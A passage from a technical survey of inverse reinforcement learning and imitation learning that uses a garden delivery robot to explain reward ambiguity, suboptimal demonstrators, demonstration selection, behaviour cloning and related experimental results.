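The last row of the table is a trivial solution. When every run earns nothing, all behaviour is optimal, so this reward is consistent with any demonstration. In a task that never ends, any constant reward has the same effect. In a task that ends, a nonzero constant favours longer or shorter runs, which is why −1 for both colours fails the top-right demonstration. Ng and Russell avoided trivial solutions by choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the demonstrated policy from its alternatives. But a reward of 1 for every demonstrated action and 0 for any other also separates them well, even though it only describes the behaviour and doesn't explain it.

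Other ambiguity comes from states the demonstrator never visited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) shows that the reward in such states can be almost anything, as long as entering them from a visited state doesn't become worthwhile. For example, the top right corner of the garden could hold a reward of 100 if the moves into that corner carried large enough penalties to cancel it. More recordings of the same route can't determine the reward there.

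Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows what the demonstrator would do everywhere. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes nothing about which behaviour is best. Neither does potential-based shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 as a safe way to give learning agents hints. It replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

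where the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and zero to any state that ends the run.

Suppose the garden robot gains two extra points whenever it moves a cell nearer the door and loses two whenever it moves a cell farther away. The gains and losses on a detour cancel, so every delivery from the start earns 8 extra points. The three routes that returned 16, 14 and 12 now return 24, 22 and 20. The robot may learn faster, but someone watching it after training can't tell whether it received the extra points.

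### A formula for every consistent reward function

Metelli and colleagues found in 2021 that every feasible reward function is the sum of a shaping term and a penalty. In the notation used here, the formula restated in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) is

$$r(s,a) = \underbrace{V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')}_{\text{shaping}} \;-\; \underbrace{A(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[a \text{ not taken in } s]}_{\text{penalty}}.$$

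$V$ can be any function of the state, and $A$ can be any nonnegative function. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for actions the demonstrator never takes in that state and 0 for the rest. Under the resulting reward function, $V(s)$ is the best return available from $s$. A demonstrated action achieves this return, and any other action falls short by $A(s,a)$.

The garden's original reward function has this form. For a robot that takes the shortest route, $V$ is 16 at the start, 17 one cell to the right and 15 one cell up. Moving right earns 16 − 17 = −1, which matches the original reward. Moving up earns 16 − 15 − $A$, which equals −1 only if $A$ is 2, the reward lost by taking a two-move detour.

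The robot's choices would look the same if that 2 were 0 or 2,000, or if every $V$ were different. The robot has four actions in each of 18 cells, so there are 72 rewards to determine. If it always takes the same action in each cell, the formula allows any number for each of the 18 values of $V$ and any nonnegative number for each of the 54 penalties, so a perfect demonstration doesn't determine any of the 72 rewards.

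### What occasional mistakes reveal

A demonstrator who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one, if costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A common model of such behaviour is entropy-regularised, or softened, optimality. The agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and a number $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Its best policy then takes every action some of the time:

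$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of the state. Both include future bonuses. If $\lambda$ is 1 and a robot goes right about 7.4 times as often as it goes up, going right is worth 2 points more than going up, because $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that the reward functions consistent with a fully known softened policy are exactly those of the form

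$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

with one for each choice of the function $v$. This is the earlier formula with a known quantity in place of the unknown penalties. In the garden, the action probabilities supply 54 independent numbers, and only the 18 values of $v$ remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

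Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. This adds another ambiguity, because reward can shift between an action's possible outcomes as long as the average stays the same. Their theorems give the limits of what unlimited data can reveal:

| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that remain undetectable |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any that leave the same actions optimal |
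| Runs by an agent that uses all the optimal actions | Also almost any change in states it never visits |
| A softened policy in every state | Shaping, and shifting reward between an action's outcomes |
| Runs of a softened policy | Also any change to moves that no run can reach |

The extra information depends on the agent making worse mistakes less often. An agent that acts at random one time in ten, regardless of how much reward it could lose, reveals no more about the reward than a perfect agent. The theorems also assume that the observer can measure the probability of very rare mistakes. With $\lambda = 1$, an agent chooses an action that is worse by 10 points about once for every 22,000 times it chooses the better one, so an ordinary set of recordings would probably contain no example of that mistake.

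### How a second environment helps

A softened policy doesn't separate the reward an agent gets now from the reward it expects later. Suppose an agent can collect a prize worth 10 points immediately, or wait a step for no reward and then collect one worth 12. With a discount factor of 0.9, collecting the first prize is worth 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8 relative to waiting. An observer can infer the −0.8 from how often the agent waits, but prizes of 0.1 and 1 would give the same figure.

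Suppose another agent wants the same prizes but has a discount factor of 0.5. For this agent, collecting the first prize is worth 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 more than waiting. The observer now has two equations, $x - 0.9y = -0.8$ and $x - 0.5y = 4$, whose only solution is $x = 10$ and $y = 12$.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove more generally that if two softened agents have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies usually determine the reward up to an added constant. The observer sets the two expressions for the reward equal and solves for the unknown values. In a problem the size of the garden, this gives 72 equations for 36 unknowns. The method fails if the environments are too similar in their effects, because some of the equations are then redundant.

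Even a unique answer may be very sensitive to error. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the prize example gives −0.8 and −0.68, and the observer calculates $y$ as 0.12/0.01. An error of 0.05 in either measurement shifts the estimate of the second prize by 5 points. With 0.9 and 0.5, the same error shifts it by only about 0.1. The observer must also know both discount factors and be right that the agents want the same thing, which would be hard to establish for two people.

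A deadline can take the place of a second environment. As time runs out, a softened agent's choices change even if its reward function doesn't, and these changes help separate immediate from future reward. This can fail if the environment restricts the agent's movements too much. A robot that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step always alternates between light and dark squares, so adding points to the light squares and subtracting a matching amount from the dark ones, adjusted for discounting, doesn't affect its behaviour. If the robot can also stay on its starting square, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's theorem shows that its behaviour determines the reward function up to a constant when the deadline is at least one step longer than the trip to the farthest square.

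A perfectly optimal demonstrator can also reveal more about the reward function in several environments than in one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two grids with the same rewards for white and grey cells but different layouts. Every reward function consistent with optimal behaviour in the first grid is also consistent with it in the second, but the reverse isn't true. An agent taught only in the second grid could therefore fail in the first, however many demonstrations it had seen.

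They also tested a program that chooses which grids to demonstrate in. It used demonstrations from an average of 4.3 grids, and the resulting agents behaved optimally in ten new ones. Agents taught with the same number of randomly chosen demonstrations did worse. The program needs to know the true reward function to choose the grids, so it is more useful to a teacher who already knows the goal than to an observer trying to discover it.

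### When the ambiguity matters

An agent that only has to behave optimally in the demonstrator's environment can use any reward function with the same optimal actions as the true one. In the six-cell grid, rewards of −1 and −3 lead to the same behaviour as −10 and −30.

Being consistent with the demonstration is a slightly weaker condition, because it allows another route to be equally good. With rewards of −1 for white cells and −2.539 for grey cells, the two routes from the top right tie, so an agent trained with them might drive through the grey cell. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that an optimal demonstrator reveals the full set of optimal actions only by using all of them. If the demonstrator always picks the same one of two equally good routes, the observer can't tell whether the other is just as good.

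An optimal demonstration also does little to determine how worse behaviours rank, which matters if training falls short of the optimum. Penalties of 5 and 500 for flattening the flowers both make the route along row 2 best. Suppose a poorly trained robot has learned only to cross the flower bed or stay parked. Crossing returns 11 with the smaller penalty and −484 with the larger one, so the robot should cross only if the penalty is 5. A fully known softened policy avoids this problem because it determines the ranking of all policies in that environment.

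The ambiguity is more dangerous when the environment changes. The robot in the garden loses one point per move and gains two for getting nearer the door. In the original garden, pressing "right" in the start cell always brings it nearer, for a net gain of one point. An observer can't tell whether the robot earns this point for getting nearer or for pressing "right" in that cell.

Then somebody installs a gate to the right of the start, so pressing "right" leaves the robot where it is. If the robot is rewarded for getting nearer, each push loses it a point, and it should go around the gate. If the robot is rewarded for pressing "right", each push gains it a point, and without discounting it does best by pushing against the gate forever. The 1999 guarantee that shaping is harmless in every environment covers only the reward for getting nearer, because that reward depends on where the robot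 ends up.

Skalse and Abate describe a more extreme case on a slippery grid whose edges wrap round. An agent that tries to go right is equally likely to land to the right, above right or below right, and the other directions work in the same way. Here are two reward functions of the kind they have in mind, with the points for landing in each neighbouring cell:

```
First reward function        Second reward function
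  -1    0   +1                 -2    0   +2
  -1  agent +1                 +1  agent -1
  -1    0   +1                 -2    0   +2
```

On the slippery grid, both reward functions give an average of 1 point for going right, −1 for going left and 0 for going up or down, so no behaviour there can distinguish them. If the grid stops being slippery, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

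Skalse and Abate prove that the usual models of the demonstrator can't guarantee good behaviour after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, or after a change in the discount factor in any environment where actions make a difference. These worst-case results show that some consistent reward function would fail badly, not that a sensible program would choose it. The result for transition probabilities also relies on letting the reward depend on where each action leads. An observer might reasonably reject the second reward function above as needlessly strange, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes such a preference explicit by favouring reward functions with a simple structure. But the observer supplies that preference and can't confirm it from the demonstration.

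Another approach, which Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, is to minimise the largest possible loss across all reward functions consistent with the demonstration. Suppose an agent has seen only the bottom-row demonstration in the six-cell grid and must now start from the top right. It knows that white cells earn −1 and that the grey cell earns between −1 and −10. Going round the grey cell loses at most 1.4 points compared with the better route, while going through it could lose 6.7. Going round is therefore safer, even though the demonstration doesn't show that it is right. The limit of −10 has to come from another source, because the demonstration is consistent with an arbitrarily low reward for the grey cell.

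## What imperfect demonstrations reveal and how many are needed

As the previous section showed, an observer who assumes that the owner drove the slow trace optimally has to conclude that moves carry no penalty. The observer can instead assume only that the owner's suboptimality gap was at most $\varepsilon$, and keep every reward function under which no other run beats the demonstration by more than $\varepsilon$.

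### How a bound on the gap limits the reward

Suppose a delivery earns 20 points, each move costs $c$, and flattening the flowers costs $f$. The slow trace returns $20-8c$, the route along row 2 returns $20-6c$, and the route across the flowers returns $20-4c-f$. Neither alternative may win by more than $\varepsilon$, so

$$2c \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad 4c - f \le \varepsilon.$$

If the observer already knows that a move costs 1 point, the bound determines what the trace reveals about the flowers:

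| Assumed bound | Flower penalties that fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 2 or more |
| 3 | 1 or more |
| 4 | any, including zero |

With a bound of 4, the owner may have been careless, so the trace is no evidence that the owner cares about the flowers. With a bound of 1, no penalty fits the trace, because the route along row 2 scores 2 points more than the demonstrated one whatever the flowers are worth. That contradiction shows that the bound is wrong. An observer who didn't know how many points a move loses would not see the contradiction, and would wrongly conclude that a move loses at most half a point.

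The same method works in any environment, because a return is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights are the behaviour's occupancy measure, $d(s,a)$, which is the discounted share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $d_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, a reward function fits when every other achievable $d$ satisfies

$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big[d(s,a) - d_E(s,a)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

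With $\varepsilon = 0$, these are the half-space conditions for an optimal demonstrator. A larger $\varepsilon$ moves each boundary outward and allows more reward functions. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the weighted sum does too, so a bound of 1 does not rule out any reward functions.

### An imperfect demonstrator beside a perfect one

Imperfect demonstrations can add information even when the observer already has perfect ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* gives an example with two states and rewards between 0 and 1. In the first state, a perfect expert takes action $A_1$ and an imperfect expert takes $A_2$. Both act the same way afterwards. The perfect expert's choice shows that $A_1$ earns at least as much as $A_2$, but the difference could be anything up to 1. If the observer knows that the imperfect expert loses at most 0.1, the difference can't exceed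 0.1.

In the garden, watching a robot that always takes the shortest route doesn't tell us the upper limit on the penalty for moving up from the start. Suppose a second driver follows the slow trace and loses at most 4 points as a result. That driver's first move is up, so the penalty for moving up can't be more than 4. We still can't put an upper limit on the penalty for turning into the pond, because neither route enters it.

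An imperfect expert adds nothing if it behaves exactly like the perfect one or if its bound is very loose. The most informative experts act differently from the perfect one but do almost as well. The cap on a mistake's penalty is looser when the expert makes that mistake rarely. If an expert makes a mistake on one visit in four, the cap can be as high as four times the bound. The paper also proves that estimating the feasible reward set from several experts takes at least as much data as estimating it from the perfect one alone, and sometimes much more.

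These caps are useful only if the reward has meaningful units. For example, a racing team might know that its junior drivers lose at most two seconds a lap. If the scale is arbitrary, an observer can satisfy the cap by dividing every reward by 100, which doesn't change the best behaviour.

### When nobody demonstrates the best behaviour

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require a perfect expert. They keep only the reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's bound, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the feasible reward set but never enlarge it. To fix the scale, they require the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

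A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

$$\varepsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the new demonstrator's bound, $\alpha$ is the share of its time spent on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and $|Z|$ is the number of pairs they did visit. If the earlier demonstrators visited 10 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere, the threshold is 0.2/10 = 0.02.

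An observer who had seen only the earlier demonstrators might suppose that each of their 10 pairs earns 0.1 and everything else earns nothing. Under this reward function they average 0.1, the highest possible score, so their behaviour can't rule it out. The new demonstrator averages only 0.08 under the same function, a gap of 0.02. If its true gap is smaller than that, this reward function must be wrong.

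Kim and colleagues also limit how wrong the remaining reward functions can be. They measure the mismatch as the largest gap that the truly best behaviour can have under any of these functions. This is at most the distance between the demonstrator's occupancy measure and that of the best behaviour, plus the demonstrator's bound. For example, a demonstrator who spends 5% of the time on the wrong pairs is at a distance of 0.1, because the 5% counts twice, once as missing from the right pairs and once as added to the wrong ones. With a bound of 0.05, the mismatch is at most 0.15. A mixture of demonstrators can replace a single one, which helps if their mistakes offset each other.

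A second guarantee requires the demonstrators to cover enough different situations to expose every seriously wrong reward function, but no demonstrator or mixture has to be close to the best behaviour. The bounds that expose these reward functions must also be tight, so the guarantee requires fairly precise knowledge of how badly the demonstrators perform.

Even a small mismatch doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Blending a badly wrong reward function with a constant one can shrink the differences between behaviours enough to satisfy any positive bound, but the blend still favours the wrong behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore add a rule that selects the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be poor.

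They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that teleport an agent to another cell. In one experiment, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The comparison method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes better runs are more likely and fits one reward function to all the demonstrators' runs. The scores below are the gap of the truly best behaviour under the inferred reward function, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

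| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second experiment is the harder test because the first includes an optimal demonstrator, the twentieth, who knows every portal. In the second, each demonstrator knows only one portal, so 19 of the 20 ignore any given portal. A method that fits all their runs together learns to ignore that portal too.

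The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tool calls. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the other four. With the feasible-set method, the model scored a perfect answer above one with at most one mistake 63.7% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75.2% when trained on all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3%, and a scorer that rated all answers equally would get 50%. The feasible-set method extracted information that no single demonstrator provided, but even with all five, the model scored the flawed answer higher about a quarter of the time.

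### Where the bound comes from

The gap between a demonstrator's performance and optimal performance depends on the true reward function, which the observer is trying to find. So the observer must already know something about the goal to know a bound on that gap. Lap times can provide that knowledge for racing drivers, but no comparable measure exists for someone who drives a parcel around a garden.

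Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown. They suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate validation data. This works if someone can measure performance independently, for example by counting correct answers. If the only evidence is more demonstrations from the same people, validation can show whether the inferred reward predicts their behaviour, but not whether it rewards a bad habit they share.

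Bounds may not always need to be precise. In the grid experiments, Kim and colleagues used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, whether it knew one portal or all 20. However, a bound that is too low can exclude the true reward function, and adding more demonstrations will never restore it.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Without any bound, the observer has to infer both what demonstrators want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. With a suitable planner, any reward function can explain any policy.

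Here are five explanations of an owner who always drives the slow trace:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Nothing matters | Drives the slow trace whatever the goal |
| Earn a point for each move in the slow trace | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Lose a point for each of those moves | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Deliver quickly and spare the flowers | Sensible, but careless about distance |
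| Avoid delivering, waste moves and flatten the flowers | Acts as the careless driver would with the opposite goal |

More recordings don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. Watching the person in other environments doesn't necessarily help either. The second-environment results in the previous section avoid this problem only because they fix the planner in advance.

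Preferring the simplest explanation can't reliably tell a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. The first three explanations need little more than the policy itself, so they are about as simple as a fitting explanation can be. The last explanation is about as simple as the fourth, because reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra symbols.

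They also argue that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the first three, because it has to specify which behaviour counts as a mistake. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for some goods than for others. A full account of a person's biases would have to include many details like this. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

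This part is only a conjecture, and it faces a good objection. If people really do have goals and a way of planning, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour might compute the plan from the goals. The first three explanations would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they contain the whole policy. The conjecture requires the reasonable explanation to be longer than necessary, and the complexity of human psychology doesn't prove that it is.

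Another part of the objection is that scientists face a similar problem. They could attribute everything in the universe to its starting conditions and nothing to its laws, yet they still find simplicity useful. But scientists can often test rival theories by their predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the Occam's razor paper, argues that two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions, so no data will ever distinguish them. Another follow-up, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, adds that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behaviour better. An observer could predict the owner perfectly using the goal in the last row of the table, but would do great harm by helping to achieve it.

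The objection is weakest against this reversed explanation because a program that minimises costs needn't be longer than one that maximises rewards. Any difference in length depends on arbitrary details of the programming language.

People nevertheless infer each other's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Asking the owner about the flowers would help, but only if the observer assumes that the answer is sincere. The theorem shows that learning goals requires assumptions of this kind, but not that they have to be elaborate.

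### Learning the demonstrator's habits

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well an observer can infer a demonstrator's goals with only a few assumptions. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and trained a neural network to imitate that planning. They then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. To avoid inferring the opposite of the true goals, they also assumed either that the demonstrator was close to optimal or that the observer knew the goals of some of the tasks.

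The 12 simulated demonstrators included shortsighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, with and without random errors. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations on small grids. The scores are the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards.

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Makes costly mistakes less often | 79.7% |
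| Habits learned, starting from near-optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Habits learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Habits learned with neither extra assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is the theorem's warning in practice. Without some assumption about competence, learning the planner and rewards together was almost useless.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about the middle rows, despite the averages, because the neural network planned imprecisely. An exact planner designed for an optimal demonstrator averaged about 96% on the six demonstrators without random errors, compared with 87% for the network that started from near-optimal planning. With random errors, the exact planner fell to about 48% while the network stayed at 86%, so learning the demonstrators' habits was worthwhile in that case. The biases were also artificial, and they were consistent across tasks, which real people's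 biases may not be.

A demonstrator's biases can even help an observer who models them correctly. In one example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so their behavior doesn't reveal which reward is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The paper also finds that an observer who wrongly assumes rationality can end up worse informed than one who ignores the demonstrations.

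### Choosing the fewest demonstrations

The number of demonstrations an observer needs depends heavily on who chooses them. In the six-cell grid from the previous section, one well-chosen demonstration was enough.

Brown and Niekum treat choosing demonstrations as a set-cover problem, where the aim is to cover every item on a list with as few sets as possible. The items are the inequalities that the optimal policy places on the reward weights, and each demonstration is a set that covers some of them. Their algorithm, SCOT, computes the inequalities from the true reward function and deletes any that the others imply. It then generates an optimal demonstration from each starting state and repeatedly picks the one that covers the most remaining inequalities.

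Brown and Niekum describe the result as a $(1-1/e)$-approximation for error-free demonstrations. For a greedy algorithm like this one, that figure normally means that a given number of picks covers at least 63% as many items as the best picks of the same number could. The standard guarantee for covering the whole list is weaker, and with 20 inequalities the algorithm could choose up to about 3.6 times as many demonstrations as necessary.

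An earlier method stopped when no demonstration further reduced the volume of the set of remaining reward weights, which can be far too soon. If a demonstrator uses two equally good actions in the same state, their values must be equal. This flattens the set, like a sheet of paper with no thickness, so its volume is zero even if many different reward functions remain.

On 20 random nine-by-nine grids, with each demonstration limited to one state and action, the methods performed as follows:

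| Method | Demonstrations | Loss of return | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, fewest samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 9 minutes |
| Volume, most samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 2.9 hours |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |

SCOT needs the true reward function, but it can be used to measure how close a learner's own questions come to the best a teacher could do. In tests on 100 grids, asking about the state where the learner might be losing the most came close to that standard. Asking where the learner was least sure of the right action ended up no better than asking at random.

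A learner can also benefit from knowing that someone is teaching it. Brown and Niekum's second algorithm favours reward functions that make the demonstrations look both optimal and well chosen for teaching. If the owner recorded the slow trace as a lesson, the robot could reason that an owner who cared only about speed would have shown it the four-move route. But if the owner was just delivering a parcel, the robot would be reading too much into the detour.

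### A learner's own test of whether it has seen enough

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner decide when to stop without knowing the true reward function. The learner assigns a probability to each possible reward function, based on how well it explains the demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. It then draws a sample of reward functions and calculates its policy's normalised regret under each:

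$$\frac{\text{best return} - \text{policy's return}}{\text{best return} - \text{random policy's return}}.$$

The learner stops asking for demonstrations when it is 95% confident that its regret is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.3, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than acting at random. To allow for chance in the sampling, it has to use the second-highest regret among 100 sampled reward functions instead of the 95th-lowest.

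The researchers compared this test with two simpler stopping rules. One stops when the learner's policy no longer changes, and the other stops when the policy correctly predicts demonstrations the learner has set aside. In simulated grid and driving tasks, the new test almost always stopped at an acceptable policy and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the prediction rule. The policy-change rule sometimes needed even fewer, but it was much less accurate because several uninformative demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged.

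Eleven people then taught the learner. With a threshold of 0.3, it needed demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid task and 25% in the driving task, while the simpler rules needed 45% to 69%. Participants also rated its policies higher, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The learner needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulator, which chose states at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the participants chose more informative states.

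The test was robust to some mistakes in the demonstrations. In simulations where up to about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, it wrongly indicated that there were enough demonstrations less than 5% of the time. The participants' error rates were 14% in the grid task and 8% in the driving task.

Older theoretical guarantees require far more demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues examined two, and the less demanding one requires 64,963 demonstrations for a regret threshold of 0.5 and more than 1.6 million for a threshold of 0.1. The new test needs fewer partly because it relies on a model of the demonstrator's mistakes, which is a stronger assumption than the older guarantees make.

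The learner must also describe the task using the same features as the demonstrator. If the robot's features leave out the flowers, it could become 95% confident in a route straight across them.

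## Training an agent from demonstrations

An agent can also learn to act from demonstrations without inferring a goal. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to predict the demonstrator's action from the state at each recorded step. It needs no reward function, but the agent has examples only for the states the demonstrator visited.

In the ten cells that the slow trace doesn't cover, the delivery robot's behaviour depends on how it generalises. Suppose a child pushes it up from row 3 into the cell to the left of the pond. Half of the owner's moves were to the right, so a robot that has learned to favour that direction drives into the water.

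### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned agent's losses can grow with the square of the length of the run. Suppose a run has $T$ steps, each worth at most 1 point, and the agent has a chance $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each step while it is still in familiar states. In the worst case, one mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it earns nothing from then on. The chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and that mistake loses at most $T-t+1$ points. The expected loss is therefore at most

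$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.55 points for a run of 10 steps and 50.5 points for a run of 100. An agent that recovered immediately after each mistake would lose only $\varepsilon T$, which is 0.1 points and 1 point for the same runs.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the learner over several rounds, gradually shifting control to it from the expert. They tested this on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published DAgger, a method that lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reaches.

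The benefit of asking the expert depends on how much damage one wrong action can do. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure this as the most an agent can lose from a single wrong action if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On the garden's paving, the agent loses at most 2 points from a wrong move, because the expert can undo it. With a small fixed limit like this, DAgger's losses grow only in proportion to the length of the run. Next to the pond, the agent can lose everything from a single wrong move, so the guarantee is much weaker.

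### When recordings are enough

DAgger can't work from recordings alone, because it needs an expert throughout training to give the correct action in the states the agent reaches. But Foster and colleagues show that an agent trained only on recordings can often avoid quadratic growth in error as tasks get longer.

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner has 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. The learner studies 100 runs and discards every candidate that disagrees with any recorded action. A candidate that would depart from the demonstrator in 10% of runs survives with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. Even if all 999 other candidates would depart that often, the chance that any of them survives is below 3%.

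The learner will therefore almost certainly match the demonstrator from start to finish in more than 90% of runs, whether a run lasts 10 steps or 1,000. Even if it earns nothing in the remaining runs, it loses at most 10% of the available return. The older calculation multiplies the worst error rate by the worst consequences, which can't occur together under these conditions.

Foster and colleagues extend this result to neural networks trained with the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the demonstrator's action. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the share of the return that the learner lost did not increase with the length of the run.

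Quadratic growth returns if the learner needs a separate policy for each step, because a longer run then requires learning more policies. It can also be unavoidable if the demonstrator chooses actions at random. The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, which is doubtful when the demonstrator is a person who notices things the recording leaves out.

### Copying the wrong cue

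Suppose a car's dashboard light comes on one step after the driver brakes and goes off one step after the driver stops braking. In a recording of 1,000 steps, the driver brakes for pedestrians 20 times. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only at the first step of each braking manoeuvre and the first step after it, so it matches the driver's action at 96% of the steps. An agent that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the agent has braked.

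*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine (2019), gave the name "causal confusion" to the problem of a learner relying on something that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it. In their experiments, imitators performed worse when given the demonstrator's previous action as extra information.

If the driver's real policy were among the agent's candidates, the agent would discard the rule about the light, since that rule is wrong whenever braking begins. But if the camera sometimes misses pedestrians, following the light may predict the driver's actions better than watching the road does. More recordings of the same kind don't help much, because the light and the brakes go together in all of them. It is more useful to ask the driver what to do in situations from the agent's own runs. When the agent approaches a pedestrian with the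 light off, the driver says to brake, which contradicts the rule. De Haan and colleagues used a similar idea. They trained a policy that could ignore different sets of inputs, then used a few expert answers or trial runs to choose which set to ignore.

### Combining demonstrations with trial and error

If a reward function is available, an agent can learn from both demonstrations and its own attempts. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which Todd Hester and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of each action in each state. The agent first trains on demonstrations alone, then explores and trains on a mixture of demonstrations and its own experience. It eventually discards old experience but keeps all the demonstrations throughout training.

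The training loss has four terms:

$$J = J_{1} + \lambda_1 J_{n} + \lambda_2 J_{E} + \lambda_3 J_{L2}.$$

- $J_1$ is the one-step loss. It compares $Q(s,a)$ with the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.
- $J_n$ makes the same comparison over $n$ steps, so that a reward late in a run affects the estimates for earlier actions sooner.
- $J_E$ is the margin loss, which favours the demonstrator's action over the alternatives. It applies only to demonstrations.
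- $J_{L2}$ penalises large network weights, which limits overfitting.

The margin loss is needed because demonstrations contain no rewards for the actions that the demonstrator didn't take. The network's estimates for those actions are arbitrary, and the agent might prefer one of them for no good reason. For a demonstrated action $a_E$, the loss is

$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a)+m(a)\big]-Q(s,a_E),$$

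where the margin $m(a)$ is zero for $a_E$ and a positive number for every other action. The loss disappears once the demonstrated action beats all the others by the margin.

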